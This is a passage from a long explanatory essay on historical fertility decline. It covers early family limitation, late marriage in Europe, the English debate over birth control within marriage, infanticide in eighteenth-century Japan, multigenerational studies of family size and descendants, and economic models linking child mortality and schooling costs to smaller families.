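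Livi-Bacci's forerunners also include Jewish communities in Italian cities such as Florence and Livorno. By the early nineteenth century these communities had fewer than about 30 births a year per thousand people, compared with close to 40 in the surrounding Catholic population. Most Italian Jews were not rich, so these communities are the best evidence that early limitation was not confined to the top of society. The usual explanation is that Jews were better educated, had higher incomes and lost fewer infants than their neighbours. Derosas (2007), in *The Jewish Anticipation of Fertility Control in Nineteenth-Century Europe*, objects that Jewish fertility was also lower than that of other groups living in similar conditions, and that births fell at different times in different Jewish communities. He suggests that being a minority mattered in itself.

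In most of these groups the fall in births lasted, but whether it spread is much less certain. Alfred Perrenoud later found smaller families in Geneva's wider population too, so the habit was probably not confined to the nineteen families. In France, births fell nationally a few decades after they did among the dukes, but other changes could have caused both declines. Italy is the clearest case where the habit did not spread. Its patricians and Jews were limiting births by the eighteenth century, yet the Princeton project dates the national decline to 1911, so their Catholic neighbours lived beside small families for more than a century without adopting the practice.

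### Greece and Rome

In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius complained that all Greece was suffering from a shortage of children. He wrote that people had grown fond of money and idleness, and either did not marry or raised only one or two of the children born to them, so as to leave them rich. When war or illness killed children in such small families, houses were left empty. His argument that these families could fail to replace themselves is sound, but he gives no figures for births, deaths or family size. Archaeologists have found fewer occupied farm sites in parts of Greece from about that time, which could reflect a falling population or a shift from small farms to large estates and towns. Polybius was also a politician from a landowning family who was trying to explain Greece's decline, and his account may apply only to families with wealth to divide.

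Roman law is better documented, but inferring birth rates from it is just as hard. The emperor Augustus sponsored marriage laws in 18 BC and AD 9 that restricted what unmarried and childless people could inherit from outside their close family, and gave privileges to parents of three children. The penalties could affect only people who expected legacies. The laws show that Augustus thought too few wealthy Romans were marrying and raising heirs, and he may have been right. But we can't tell from them whether wealthy couples were stopping at two children, marrying late, failing to conceive or losing children to disease. His censuses counted about 4.1 million citizens in 28 BC and 4.9 million in AD 14. Historians disagree about whom those censuses included, and Rome was granting citizenship to outsiders, so the increase doesn't show whether couples were limiting births either.

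Roman Egypt is the one part of the ancient world with usable family records. Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier analysed about 300 household census returns from the first three centuries AD and estimated that women had about six births each. Births fell with the mother's age much as they do under natural fertility. The sample is small, and Egyptian villagers may have behaved differently from Roman senators, but the available figures for ordinary people under Roman rule show no sign that couples stopped having children early. Greek and Roman elites may have limited their families, but nobody knows by how much or for how long, and there is no sign that the practice spread to the rest of the population.

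### Late marriage

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal drew a line across Europe from Leningrad to Trieste. West of it, women typically first married in their mid-twenties, and often more than a tenth never married. East of it, nearly all women married, most of them young. In 1900, 80 per cent of Swedish women in their early twenties were single, compared with 16 per cent in Serbia. Hajnal traced the western pattern back to at least the seventeenth century.

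Late marriage prevented more births than anything the elite families did, because many more people practised it. *Malthus in the Bedroom* (Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf, 2017) finds that women in 26 English parishes between 1540 and 1850 married at 24.5 on average and had births about two and a half years apart. A woman who married at 18 and had births at that pace would have had two or three more children. If 15 per cent of women also never married and had no children, births per woman would fall by another 15 per cent.

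Couples in this region usually waited to marry until they could set up a household, so economists since Malthus have seen late marriage as a way of matching births to resources. English birth rates both rose and fell. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield estimated that births per woman rose from about four in the 1660s to about six in the 1810s, largely because people married younger and fewer stayed single. The link to wages is less certain. Cinnirella and colleagues estimate that women married about 23 per cent faster when real wages were one standard deviation higher, but the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Other researchers have found that English women married later when women's wages were higher.

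People married late across half of Europe for centuries, but this kept births moderate rather than starting a decline. Wrigley (1985), in *The fall in marital fertility*, argued that even the first part of France's nineteenth-century decline had much in common with these traditional ways of controlling population. On that view, limiting births within marriage at first had the same effect in France as late marriage had in neighbouring countries, and only the later part of the decline resembled the decline in the rest of Europe.

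### The dispute over married couples in England

The Cambridge historians who first reconstructed family histories from the 26 parishes' records concluded that natural fertility was the norm. Cinnirella and colleagues used about 62,000 births from the same records to re-examine whether couples took longer to conceive again when they had more living children.

Some couples conceive more easily than others, so they have shorter gaps between births and are more likely to reach a fifth or sixth child. Because these couples make up more of the large families, large families might have gaps as short as small ones even if every couple slowed down as their family grew. When Cinnirella and colleagues compared couples with one another, mothers of two to five living children conceived only about 10 per cent more slowly than mothers of one. They then compared each woman only with herself at other times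 in her marriage, which removes lasting differences between couples. In this comparison, a mother of five conceived at about a ninth of her earlier rate.

Clark and Cummins (2019), in *Randomness in the Bedroom*, argue that the comparison itself creates this effect. A woman's number of living children usually rises when she gives birth. She is then unlikely to conceive for many months, mainly because she is nursing, and after that her chances recover. Because the statistical model had no measure of nursing, its best fit was a large drop in fertility with each extra child, offset by a steep rise with age. This implied that women were seven times as fertile at 40 as in their early twenties, which is biologically impossible.

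Clark and Cummins also simulated women whose births depended on their age and on a fixed personal level of fertility. None of these women limited their births, but the same method made it look as if they did. The table gives the estimated rate of having or conceiving another child, relative to 1 for a mother with one living child.

| Living children | Real couples, compared with one another | Real women, each compared with herself | Simulated women with no birth control, each compared with herself |
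|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Cinnirella and colleagues had checked their result within narrow age bands, where fertility should hardly change with age, but this introduced a different error. To count in the band from 30 to 34, a woman needed two births within it, so the gap between those births had to be short, while the next gap could extend past age 35. The gaps averaged 822 days after the earlier birth and 1,087 days after the later one, which looks as if women were slowing their childbearing even if none were.

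In their reply, *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England* (2019), Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf stopped comparing each woman with herself. They instead grouped couples by how long they took to have a first child, a rough guide to how easily they conceived. Mothers of five conceived at 0.82 times the rate of mothers of one. Another model, which estimated an underlying level of fertility for each family, gave 0.66. Both results still suggest some control, but most of the original effect is gone. At those rates, a couple would have had between half a birth and one birth fewer over the ten years that typically separated the first child from the last.

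The other tests mostly favour Clark and Cummins. Using the same parishes, they compared women who married in their teens with women who married in their late twenties. At 30, the early brides had an average of 2.95 living children and the late brides 1.41. If couples were limiting their families, the early brides should have had fewer births from then on. But both groups had the same birth rate in their early thirties, and their rates fell at the same pace afterwards. Clark and Cummins acknowledge that such tests can rule out couples stopping once they had as many children as they wanted, but not couples spacing their births widely from the start.

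Clark, Cummins and Curtis used twins to get around that problem. If a couple aren't counting their children, they will carry on as before after having twins and end up with one more birth than similar couples. Couples who want a certain number will have fewer births later, either by stopping sooner or by waiting longer. In English genealogies for marriages before 1880, twins added 0.99 births, whereas complete control would have given 0.43. In Québec they added 1.03. But in the 26 disputed parishes they added 0.83, which is closer to the 0.75 expected with control. Too few of the recorded twins in those parishes were of the same sex, so some were probably siblings of different ages baptised together, which would lower the figure. In the English genealogies, up to 35 per cent of couples could still have been aiming for a particular number, at 95 per cent confidence.

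A lottery in London's docklands provides the main new evidence on the other side. From 1758 to 1872 a charity school held draws among its former pupils, and the winner received £100 if she married within six months. Because chance decided who married early, Henderson (2025), in *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England*, could test whether marrying later reduced the number of children. Births were about two and a half years apart, so each year's delay should have meant 0.4 fewer births. He estimates almost no reduction by the age of 35, and infers that women who married later had their children closer together. But he had only 103 women, had to fill in births that seemed to be missing from the registers, and could reject the 0.4 figure only at the 90 per cent level. The lottery also began well into the eighteenth century.

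Hard times may have lengthened the gaps between births without any couple aiming for a particular number of children. Cinnirella and colleagues found that couples conceived about 10 per cent faster when real wages were one standard deviation higher. Clark and Cummins reply that hunger could explain this, since badly fed women conceive less easily. Cinnirella and colleagues controlled for death rates and temperatures but had no data on what women ate or how long they breastfed. *Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London* notes that historians generally consider breastfeeding the main influence on English birth intervals.

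On this evidence, few English couples before 1850 stopped having children once they reached a chosen number. Some may have postponed a birth in a bad year, which would have matched births to resources. Births within marriage stayed high until the late nineteenth century, so neither practice produced a lasting fall before then.

### Infanticide in eastern Japan

Villagers in eastern Japan limited their families far more than English couples did, mostly by killing newborns, a practice known by the euphemism *mabiki*, "thinning the shoots". The historian Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013) describes parts of eighteenth-century Japan where couples raised only two or three children and villages shrank.

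He worked from about 3,300 population registers covering more than a thousand villages in ten provinces. The registers omit newborns who were killed, so he counted the young children living with their parents and added an estimate, based on assumed death rates, of those who had died naturally. Robert Eskildsen, reviewing the book in *Pacific Affairs*, finds the assumptions plausible but notes that death rates in particular are hard to estimate.

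Drixler (2015), in *Conjuring the Ghosts of Missing Children*, simulated the pregnancies and births that this population should have had between 1660 and 1872, and compared them with the records to estimate how many children were missing. In several decades of the eighteenth century, at least 40 per cent of pregnancies must have ended in abortion or infanticide, though the method can't cleanly separate the two.

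Many parents believed that a large family led to poverty, and the gifts expected at a birth were expensive. Some Buddhist priests taught that the dead could become ancestral spirits if their descendants kept up the rituals, so a household needed a secure heir more than many children. Keeping families small left too few children to replace their parents in the shrinking villages, even though it looks like a way of matching the number of children to a household's means.

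The practice lasted for generations but varied from district to district, and it did not start a permanent decline in births. Local rulers began to monitor pregnancies, condemn infanticide and pay families to raise children. Drixler argues that these measures helped reduce infanticide in the nineteenth century. By 1925 women in the same region were having nearly six children each. When Japan's births fell steeply after the Second World War, eastern villagers returned to a family size that some of their ancestors had kept two centuries earlier.

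## Did smaller families cost people descendants?

In the modern populations where researchers have followed families for two generations or more, people who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren. Their children did better at school and earned more, but did not have enough extra children to make up the difference. The answer is less clear before the transition. In colonial Quebec, couples who took a few months longer to have their first child had slightly more great-great-grandchildren. In England, rich men left more surviving children than poor men until about 1780, and then lost that advantage.

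### From nests to families

Under the adaptive hypothesis, parents who have fewer children and provide better for each may leave more descendants in the end. The idea goes back to the British ornithologist David Lack, who began publishing on clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays in one nesting, in the 1940s. Lack argued that selection works on individuals, whereas earlier biologists thought that birds with high death rates laid large clutches to keep the species going. He expected birds to lay about as many eggs as they could feed young, because birds that laid fewer would soon have their descendants outnumbered, and chicks in larger clutches would go hungry, so fewer would survive.

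In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) describe how Lack tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents had more chicks than they had hatched and others had fewer. If he was right, the parents he left alone should have raised the most young. Biologists have since repeated the experiment on many species, with mixed results. Kestrels given extra chicks raised more young that season but were less likely to survive to breed again, so they had fewer young over their lifetimes.

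Researchers can make the same mistake with people if they count children but not grandchildren. Parents can pass on land, money and schooling, so the benefits of a small family might take generations to appear. But researchers can't move babies between households as Lack moved chicks, so they have to compare families that already differ in size, and whatever caused the difference may also affect how the children fare.

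### How much better must each child do?

The basic test is a multiplication:

grandchildren = children born × share who survive × births per survivor

Suppose one couple has two children and another has six. If the children in both families are equally likely to survive, each child in the smaller family must have three times as many children as each child in the larger one for the couples to have equal numbers of grandchildren. Better survival in the smaller family lowers that multiple. The values below are made up.

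| | Share surviving in family of six | Share surviving in family of two | Survivors | Births per survivor the small family needs, as a multiple of the large family's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths, mostly in large families | 0.33 | 0.90 | 2.0 and 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fewer deaths | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.6 and 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Almost no deaths | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.9 and 2.0 | 3.0 |

In the first case, the small family has nearly caught up before its children have any children. In the last, its children have to make up the whole difference by having more children themselves. If the six each have two children, their parents have twelve grandchildren, and the smaller family's two children would need to have six each to match that. Better child survival therefore removed the easiest way for a small family to have as many descendants as a large one.

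A smaller family's line could also catch up in later generations. Suppose it starts at a third of the size of the other line, but its members have 20 per cent more surviving children in every generation after the first. It would draw level after about six more generations, since 1.2 to the sixth power is almost exactly three. With an advantage of 5 per cent, it would need about 23 generations. So a modest advantage is enough if it lasts, but it has to raise the number of surviving children, not just their incomes.

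Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, note that many early attempts to explain low fertility as adaptive were theoretical models that did not examine what people actually did. One of these, by the anthropologists James Boone and Karen Kessler, relied on rare disasters such as famines and epidemics. If these kill mostly the poor, a family that puts wealth and status ahead of having many children might have fewer descendants than larger families in ordinary times but more after a disaster. Testing this model would require records that span such a disaster.

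### Large families before the transition

Before the transition, having many children usually reduced each child's chances of survival, but seldom by enough for smaller families to end up with more surviving children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of small-scale and historical farming populations and found that children in large families were more likely to die. Yet in all but one of those studies, the women with the most births also had the most surviving children. Very short gaps between births were a clearer danger, as among the !Kung foragers of southern Africa, which is a reason to space births rather than to have few.

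Such comparisons can understate or overstate how much a large family harms its children. Richer parents can have more children and also feed each of them better, which hides some of the harm. A couple who lose a baby may have another to replace it, which makes it look as if the extra birth led to the death.

Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow three generations, and grouped families by the husband's occupation. Among landless families, each extra birth added less to the mother's fitness, because fewer of her children survived to have children of their own. They did not find these diminishing returns among landowners. If this pattern was general, poor couples had the stronger evolutionary reason to limit births. But most of the early cases of family limitation,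 from Geneva's patricians to the French dukes, were among the rich.

In east African herding societies, where sons need property to marry, men with more brothers had fewer children. In rural Ethiopia, Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu compared families who passed land from father to son with families who had received it through a government redistribution. Where sons inherited land, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children, but brothers made little difference where the government had allotted the land. This contrast makes it likelier that inheritance itself was the cause.

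These are the conditions in which the adaptive hypothesis is most plausible, since each extra son leaves the others with less of the property they need to start a family. Yet Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that parents there typically gave most of the property to one son or delayed the marriages of others, rather than having fewer children. Because so many children died, a couple could not know which son would live to inherit, and it was worth having more than one.

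### Albuquerque and Uppsala

Once nearly all children survive, having a small family can lead to more descendants only if the children go on to have more children themselves. In 1995 Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues published a test of this, using interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. If smaller families had led to more descendants, men with a moderate number of children would have had the most grandchildren. Children from large families did get less schooling and earn less, so parents faced a trade-off between how many children they had and how much those children earned.

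Kaplan's team considered the sample representative of the city, but later researchers called it opportunistic. The study also counted descendants only as far as grandchildren and included only men. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better records. It started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Hospital and census records showed the size and social position of each person's family of origin, and national registers identified nearly all the descendants born by the end of 2009. By then the grandchildren's generation was complete, but the great-grandchildren's was not.

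The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort itself had 1.7, so these families were living through the fertility decline. Growing up with few siblings was a clear social advantage. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, had incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and were far more likely to go to university. The benefit was greatest for children of high social position, and some of it reached their grandchildren.

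However, people from small families did not have more children of their own. If anything, people from families of seven or more children had slightly more than people from families of one or two, though the difference was small enough to be chance. For a family of two to produce as many grandchildren as a family of six, each child would need to have three times as many children. In Uppsala, children from small families had close to no advantage in the number of children they had.

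Goodman and colleagues then found that the more children cohort members had, the more grandchildren they had. The increase was almost linear right up to the largest families, with no peak at a moderate family size. This held for people from both richer and poorer homes, so a better start in life does not by itself explain the larger families' results.

Counting heads in 2009 favours families who have children young, because more of their great-grandchildren have already been born. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each person's long-term fitness from all living descendants:

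estimated fitness = Σ r × v

Here r is how closely a descendant is related to the original person. It is 0.5 for a child and 0.25 for a grandchild, and it halves with each further generation. v is the number of further children that descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and number of children so far. A grandchild who could expect two more children adds 0.5 to the sum, while a son or daughter past childbearing age adds nothing. The sum is a forecast of how often living descendants will pass on the person's genes.

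The number of children a person had correlated strongly with this estimate (0.84), and the number of grandchildren correlated even more strongly (0.97). The correlation was weaker for great-grandchildren (0.73) because families were at different stages. Poorer families had more great-grandchildren by 2009 mainly because each generation had started having children younger. Goodman and colleagues point out that starting young raises a family's long-run share only if it also brings more children or the population is growing. In a shrinking population, shorter generations may only make the line die out sooner.

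The Uppsala results also make it unlikely that small families would later catch up in number of descendants. After allowing for social position, the size of the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education in the cohort, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren. To catch up, small families would have needed a lasting advantage that led to more children, but their educational advantage was fading.

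A few objections remain. People who had many children may have been healthier or more attractive as partners in ways the registers do not record, and may have passed those qualities on. Large families would then look better than they would be for an average couple, but this bias would have to hide a very large penalty for the hypothesis to hold. Sweden also had no famine and fought no war between 1915 and 2009, so the data cannot test Boone and Kessler's idea about disasters. The estimate also leaves out help given to nieces, nephews and other relatives, which counts toward inclusive fitness.

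The cohort came from one region of one country, but Goodman and colleagues cite similar findings for American military personnel and German physicians. Those studies followed only one further generation. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude from the multi-generation evidence that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximize fitness.

### Colonial Quebec

The main evidence that having more children could mean fewer descendants comes from Quebec before 1800. *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019) used a genealogy of nearly half a million people, reconstructed from Catholic parish registers. Galor and Klemp studied fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, rather than how many children couples chose to have. Couples usually tried for a baby as soon as they married, so they measured fecundity by the time from the wedding to the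 first birth.

In an earlier version of the study, *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) traced four generations of descendants from people born in Quebec by 1685. They compared people descended from the same founding mother, to allow for shared genes and background, and controlled for age at marriage, literacy and place of birth. They left out couples whose first child came less than 38 weeks after the wedding, and those who took more than about two years to conceive.

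The couples with the most great-great-grandchildren had their first child about 65 weeks after marriage, compared with a median of 53 weeks. The table compares them with couples whose first child was born 38 weeks after marriage.

| Descendants | Difference for couples with a first birth at 65 weeks |
|---|---|
| Children | 0.3 fewer |
| Grandchildren | 0.6 more |
| Great-grandchildren | 9.5 more |
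| Great-great-grandchildren | 15 more |

The average person in the sample had 294 great-great-grandchildren, so the final advantage was about 5 per cent. Galor and Klemp say the advantage arose because the children of less fecund couples were more likely to survive and marry, married younger and were more often literate.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. The slower couples had only 0.3 fewer births. *Early and adult life environmental effects on reproductive performance in preindustrial women* gives figures for a similar population, a sample of 3,959 Quebec women born between 1640 and 1729. They had 33,878 children, of whom 19,865 survived to adulthood, or about 8.6 births and five survivors per woman. Losing 0.3 of 8.6 births is a reduction of about 3.5 per cent. The remaining children had to do only slightly better to make up for it, and since two in five children died before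 adulthood, there was plenty of room for improvement.

It is also unclear how well the interval measures fecundity. A first birth at 65 weeks is half a year later than one at 38 weeks. If births are about two years apart, the delay alone accounts for a loss of about a quarter of a birth, close to the 0.3 that Galor and Klemp report. Equally fecund couples may conceive in the first month or the eighth by chance, and the economists used that random variation to isolate the effect of the interval from other differences between families. But the more the interval reflects chance, the less evidence it provides about couples who were naturally less fecund.

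The sample also includes only people with at least one great-great-grandchild, so it leaves out every family line that died out sooner. If having more children protected a line against dying out, the analysis would miss that benefit. The published article nevertheless argues that selection was lowering fecundity in Quebec. Kimball (2019) reports in *Evolutionary changes played a crucial role in industrialization, study finds* that Galor and Klemp had similar preliminary results for Britain between 1541 and 1871, and that Galor sees them as support for a theory that such selection helped bring about industrialization. An advantage to slightly slower conception falls far short of showing that selection had this effect.

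*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* (2022) traces the descendants of Quebec's settlers to the twentieth century. Settlers with a larger effective family size, meaning more children who went on to have families themselves, were more likely to have descendants centuries later. This is compatible with Galor and Klemp, since a couple with slightly fewer births could have more children who grew up and married.

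The Quebec and Uppsala results can both be right if the number of descendants rises with family size until families are very large, and only then falls. Quebec couples, at eight or nine births, were near the peak, and some may have been past it. The Swedish cohort averaged 1.7 children, far below it. The downturn is also more likely where many children die or fail to marry, as in Quebec, than where nearly all grow up. The Quebec result therefore does not support the idea that a couple today would have more descendants by stopping at two.

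### When wealth stopped bringing more children

Another way to look for divergence is to compare richer and poorer people. If richer people could support more children but did not have more, they were probably leaving fewer descendants than they could have. Wills make it possible to date when richer people in England stopped having more children, because men usually named their living children in them.

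*Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) found that among men who left wills between 1585 and 1638, the richest had twice as many surviving children as the poorest. *Malthus to Modernity* (Clark and Cummins) followed the pattern into later periods, using 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914, grouped by when the men had married. Rich men who married before about 1780 left more than four surviving children on average, while those who married later left three or fewer, about the same as everyone else. Poorer men were leaving more surviving children than before, so the change among the rich does not appear in national averages.

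The 2010 version of *Malthus to Modernity* divides English history into three periods. Until 1780 the rich had more surviving children, from 1780 to 1890 there was no difference between classes, and after 1890 the higher classes had fewer. The rich lost their advantage about a century before births per woman began their lasting fall in England.

The poor men in the sample may have been unusual, because even by 1862 only 2 per cent of men in the lowest group left wills, compared with about 65 per cent of high-status men. To check this, Clark and Cummins traced 47 men who died that year leaving wills and 48 who died without. In the censuses, the two groups had almost the same number of children, 1.98 and 2.02 per man. That is reassuring for the 1860s, although the sample is tiny. But class made little difference to family size then, so the result does not show that poor men with wills were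 typical in 1650.

Other historians found no such advantage for the rich. T. H. Hollingsworth calculated that English ducal families generally had fewer surviving children than average between 1350 and 1729, and E. A. Wrigley and his colleagues called differences between occupations trivial before 1837. Clark and Cummins reply that occupation is a poor guide to wealth, since one farmer might have ten times the land of another. Nina Boberg-Fazlic, Paul Sharp and Jacob Weisdorf later analysed the Cambridge parish records and found higher fertility among higher-status occupations before 1750. Their finding strengthens the case for an early advantage because it doesn't rely on the wills, although the gap was smaller and the dukes may have been an exception at the very top.

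The number of children in English wills could have fallen without couples stopping early. Wills count the children who were still alive, so men may have married later, fathered fewer children or lost more of them. Whatever the cause, the fall matters for fitness. A man who left three surviving children instead of four would need each of them to have a third more children to give him as many grandchildren. The wills do not show whether the children did.

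Census evidence suggests that the link had reversed in much of the West by 1900. Martin Dribe, J. David Hacker and Francesco Scalone used censuses from around that year in Canada, Iceland, Norway, Sweden and the United States to count the young children living with married women. These counts leave out children who had died, so they are closer to a measure of surviving children than of births. Higher-status couples generally had fewer young children at home. The counts cover only young children at one date, so they cannot show completed family size, but they make it unlikely that better survival was making up for the lower birth rates of the well-off.

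The dates probably differ between countries. In *Why did fertility decline*, Cummins found that wealthier people in both England and France had more children before the transition and fewer once it began, with the richest limiting their families first. French births began to fall about a century before English ones, so the reversal presumably came earlier in France. It came much later in Chile. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022) examined Chilean women who had lived through the transition and finished having children. They averaged 2.7 births, and those of higher social position had fewer.

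### Is low fertility maladaptive?

Gert Stulp and Louise Barrett argued in 2016 against treating modern fertility as simply maladaptive. In their view, researchers had too readily taken the weak or negative link between wealth and family size as proof that people in rich societies no longer behave as evolutionary theory predicts. Wealth can mean income, savings, property or education, and these may affect births in different ways. A survey at a single date also cannot show whether a couple was already poor before having children or became poor by having them. In most of the studies they reviewed that followed people over time, wealth increased fertility.

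Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, show that the link between wealth and number of children depends on how wealth is measured. They used a large American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. Men with higher incomes and more property tended to have more children. Among women, higher income tended to go with fewer children, but greater net worth was more likely to go with more. Other researchers had reached different conclusions from the same survey, which Stulp and colleagues attribute to reasonable choices about whom to include and what to control for.

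Results from Sweden also show that, at least for men, Vining's claim that fertility falls as success rises was too sweeping. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers using scores from military conscription tests, which removes much of the influence of family background. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest had 0.14 more. In the Uppsala cohort, sons from higher-status homes also had more children, largely because fewer of them were childless. Morita's (2018) review, *Demographic studies enhance the understanding of evolutionarily (mal)adaptive behaviors and phenomena*, found that the link between status and number of children varies greatly in modern low-fertility societies.

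But a positive link between wealth and children does not show that either rich or poor people are having as many as they could. Suppose rich men average 2.2 children and poor men 1.8. Both groups would still leave more descendants if they averaged four. Stulp and Barrett accept that fertility appears to be below the level that would maximize fitness. They object mainly to the conclusion that people's reproductive decisions no longer respond sensibly to their circumstances. A couple who put off a child because their jobs are insecure may be responding in a way that served their ancestors well.

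Kaplan's model is closer to this than the word "maladaptive" suggests, because parents in it still respond to what investment in a child will bring. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002), which he wrote with Lancaster and two colleagues, adds that many educated people have fewer children than they want because they spend years on training and finding a suitable partner, and then have too little fertile time left.

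That possibility limits what the multi-generation studies can show about any particular person. The Uppsala study compares people who had two children with people who had five, but some of those with two may not have been able to have five, since some had probably married late, lost a partner or been unable to conceive. The case for divergence is stronger for a whole population. Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 had about half as many children as their parents, although they were richer and lost fewer babies. It is hard to believe that so many of them were unable to have more.

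## Did fewer child deaths or costlier children make families smaller?

Better child survival explains part of the fall in births, because parents needed fewer births to raise the same number of children. It does not explain why parents began raising fewer children, which most economists attribute to the rising cost of each child, especially schooling. Evidence from nineteenth-century Prussia supports this explanation. But births in rural France fell too early for the usual versions of it to explain, and some poorer countries now have lower birth rates than rich ones.

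### How much survival can explain

Suppose a couple want four children who live to grow up. If two-thirds of children survive, they need six births on average, and if 95 per cent survive, they need about 4.2. Their births fall by 30 per cent, but they still raise four children.

In England, births and surviving children both fell. Doepke (2005), in *Child mortality and fertility decline*, gives 4.9 births per woman in 1861, with 3.6 children surviving to age five, and 2.1 births in 1951, with 2.0 surviving. At 1951 death rates, raising 3.6 children would have taken about 3.7 births. Better survival could thus account for 1.2 of the fall of 2.8 births, or a little over 40 per cent. Malani and Jacob's figure for the world since 1950 is similar, at 36 per cent. The loss of the other 1.6 births left English couples with fewer surviving children than in 1861.

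Doepke's analysis suggests that even this gives survival too much credit. Parents spend something on every baby, including those who die, so the cost of one surviving child is

cost per birth / share surviving + further cost of raising a survivor

Doepke assumes that the second cost is five times the first. If the first is 1 unit and the second is 5, a surviving child cost about 6.4 units at the 1861 survival rate and 6.0 at the 1951 rate. This slight fall in cost should have led parents to want more surviving children. Doepke fitted three versions of a standard economic model to England in 1861 and then changed only the death rates. In most runs, births fell from about five to about four, while surviving children rose from 3.7 to 3.9 or 4.0.

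Better survival could reduce the number of surviving children if parents previously had extra babies as insurance against child deaths. Suppose a couple must decide on all their births in advance and want to be 95 per cent sure of at least four survivors. If two-thirds of children survive, they need nine births, and on average six of those children live. If 95 per cent survive, they need only five births, and on average 4.75 live.

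But real couples have children one at a time, and most child deaths come early in life, so parents can wait and have another baby if they lose one. Doepke tried the model with parents who badly wanted to avoid having too few children and cared little about the expense of having too many. When these parents had to decide in advance how many children to have, the lower death rates cut the number who survived from 3.7 to 1.9. When they could decide after each birth, the number rose to 3.9.

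Evidence from real families also suggests that insurance was too weak to explain the fall. Using the American censuses of 1900 and 1910, Michael Haines estimated that each child death was associated with 0.6 to 0.8 extra births, some of them insurance and some replacements. At that rate, preventing ten deaths would have prevented six to eight births and left families with two to four more surviving children. Some of the replacement was not deliberate, because a mother who loses a baby stops nursing and can conceive again sooner.

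### Where births fell first

Infant deaths also fell too late in several countries to have started the decline in births. Doepke compares births with infant mortality, the share of babies who die in their first year. In the United Kingdom, births were falling substantially before 1880, but infant mortality rose over the next two decades and dropped quickly only after 1900. In France, births were already falling in 1830, but infant mortality stayed high until nearly 1900. White Americans had fewer and fewer children from the start of the nineteenth century, but their infant mortality fell substantially only after 1880. Britain's overall death rate had started to fall in the 1790s, but babies benefited little.

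Germany and Sweden fit the survival explanation better, because infant mortality there fell considerably before the main decline in births. Francine van de Walle found that the order also varied within countries. Infant deaths fell first in most Swiss districts, births generally fell first in Belgium and England, and German districts split about evenly. Across Europe's provinces between 1870 and 1930, changes in infant mortality and fertility were mostly unrelated.

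Some evidence better supports the idea that fewer child deaths made families smaller. Patrick Galloway and colleagues followed Prussian districts from 1875 to 1910 and found that births fell about one for one with child deaths in the countryside, and by even more in the cities. But both were falling steadily, so almost any other change over those years could have produced the same pattern, and Galloway's team thought their estimate was probably too high. Infant mortality may also be the wrong measure, because deaths among English children aged one to four were falling from about the 1870s, much closer to when births began to decline.

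Better health could have made families smaller indirectly, by making it worthwhile for parents to invest more in each child. Chakraborty (2010) argues that the infections that killed some children left others in poor health for life, so parents gained less from investing in them. In the model by Kaplan and colleagues, parental investment also depends on the risk of death, along with the returns to skill.

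Doepke found no such effect from child deaths alone. In a version of the model with schooling, better survival led parents to school their children slightly less. Most children who died did so before school age, so their parents had spent nothing on their schooling, and lower death rates made every child cheaper. In this model, English women in 1951 would have had 1.8 surviving children instead of 2.0 if child mortality had stayed at its 1861 level. The model leaves out lasting ill health, so it does not rule out Chakraborty's mechanism. But Chakraborty notes that French life expectancy began its steady rise only around 1872, long after births had begun to fall in many regions.

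### The quantity–quality model

Parents could afford to raise more children than before, yet they raised fewer. The economist Gary Becker proposed an explanation in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960), which compared children to durable goods such as cars and houses. A family that gets richer usually buys a better car rather than many more cars. Becker argued that richer parents likewise spend more on each child without having many more children. Economists call spending per child "quality", a term that refers only to what parents provide, such as a separate bedroom, music lessons or college.

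A family with 60 units to spend on children can raise six at 10 units each. If schooling costs another 10 units per child, the family can raise three at 20 each.

| Number of children | Spending on each | Cost of one more child at the same standard | Cost of spending 1 unit more on every child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, built their model on the last two columns. Total spending on children is the number of children multiplied by the spending on each, so increasing one makes the other more expensive. An extra child costs more when parents spend a lot on each, because they must spend as much on the new one, and raising the spending per child costs more when there are many children.

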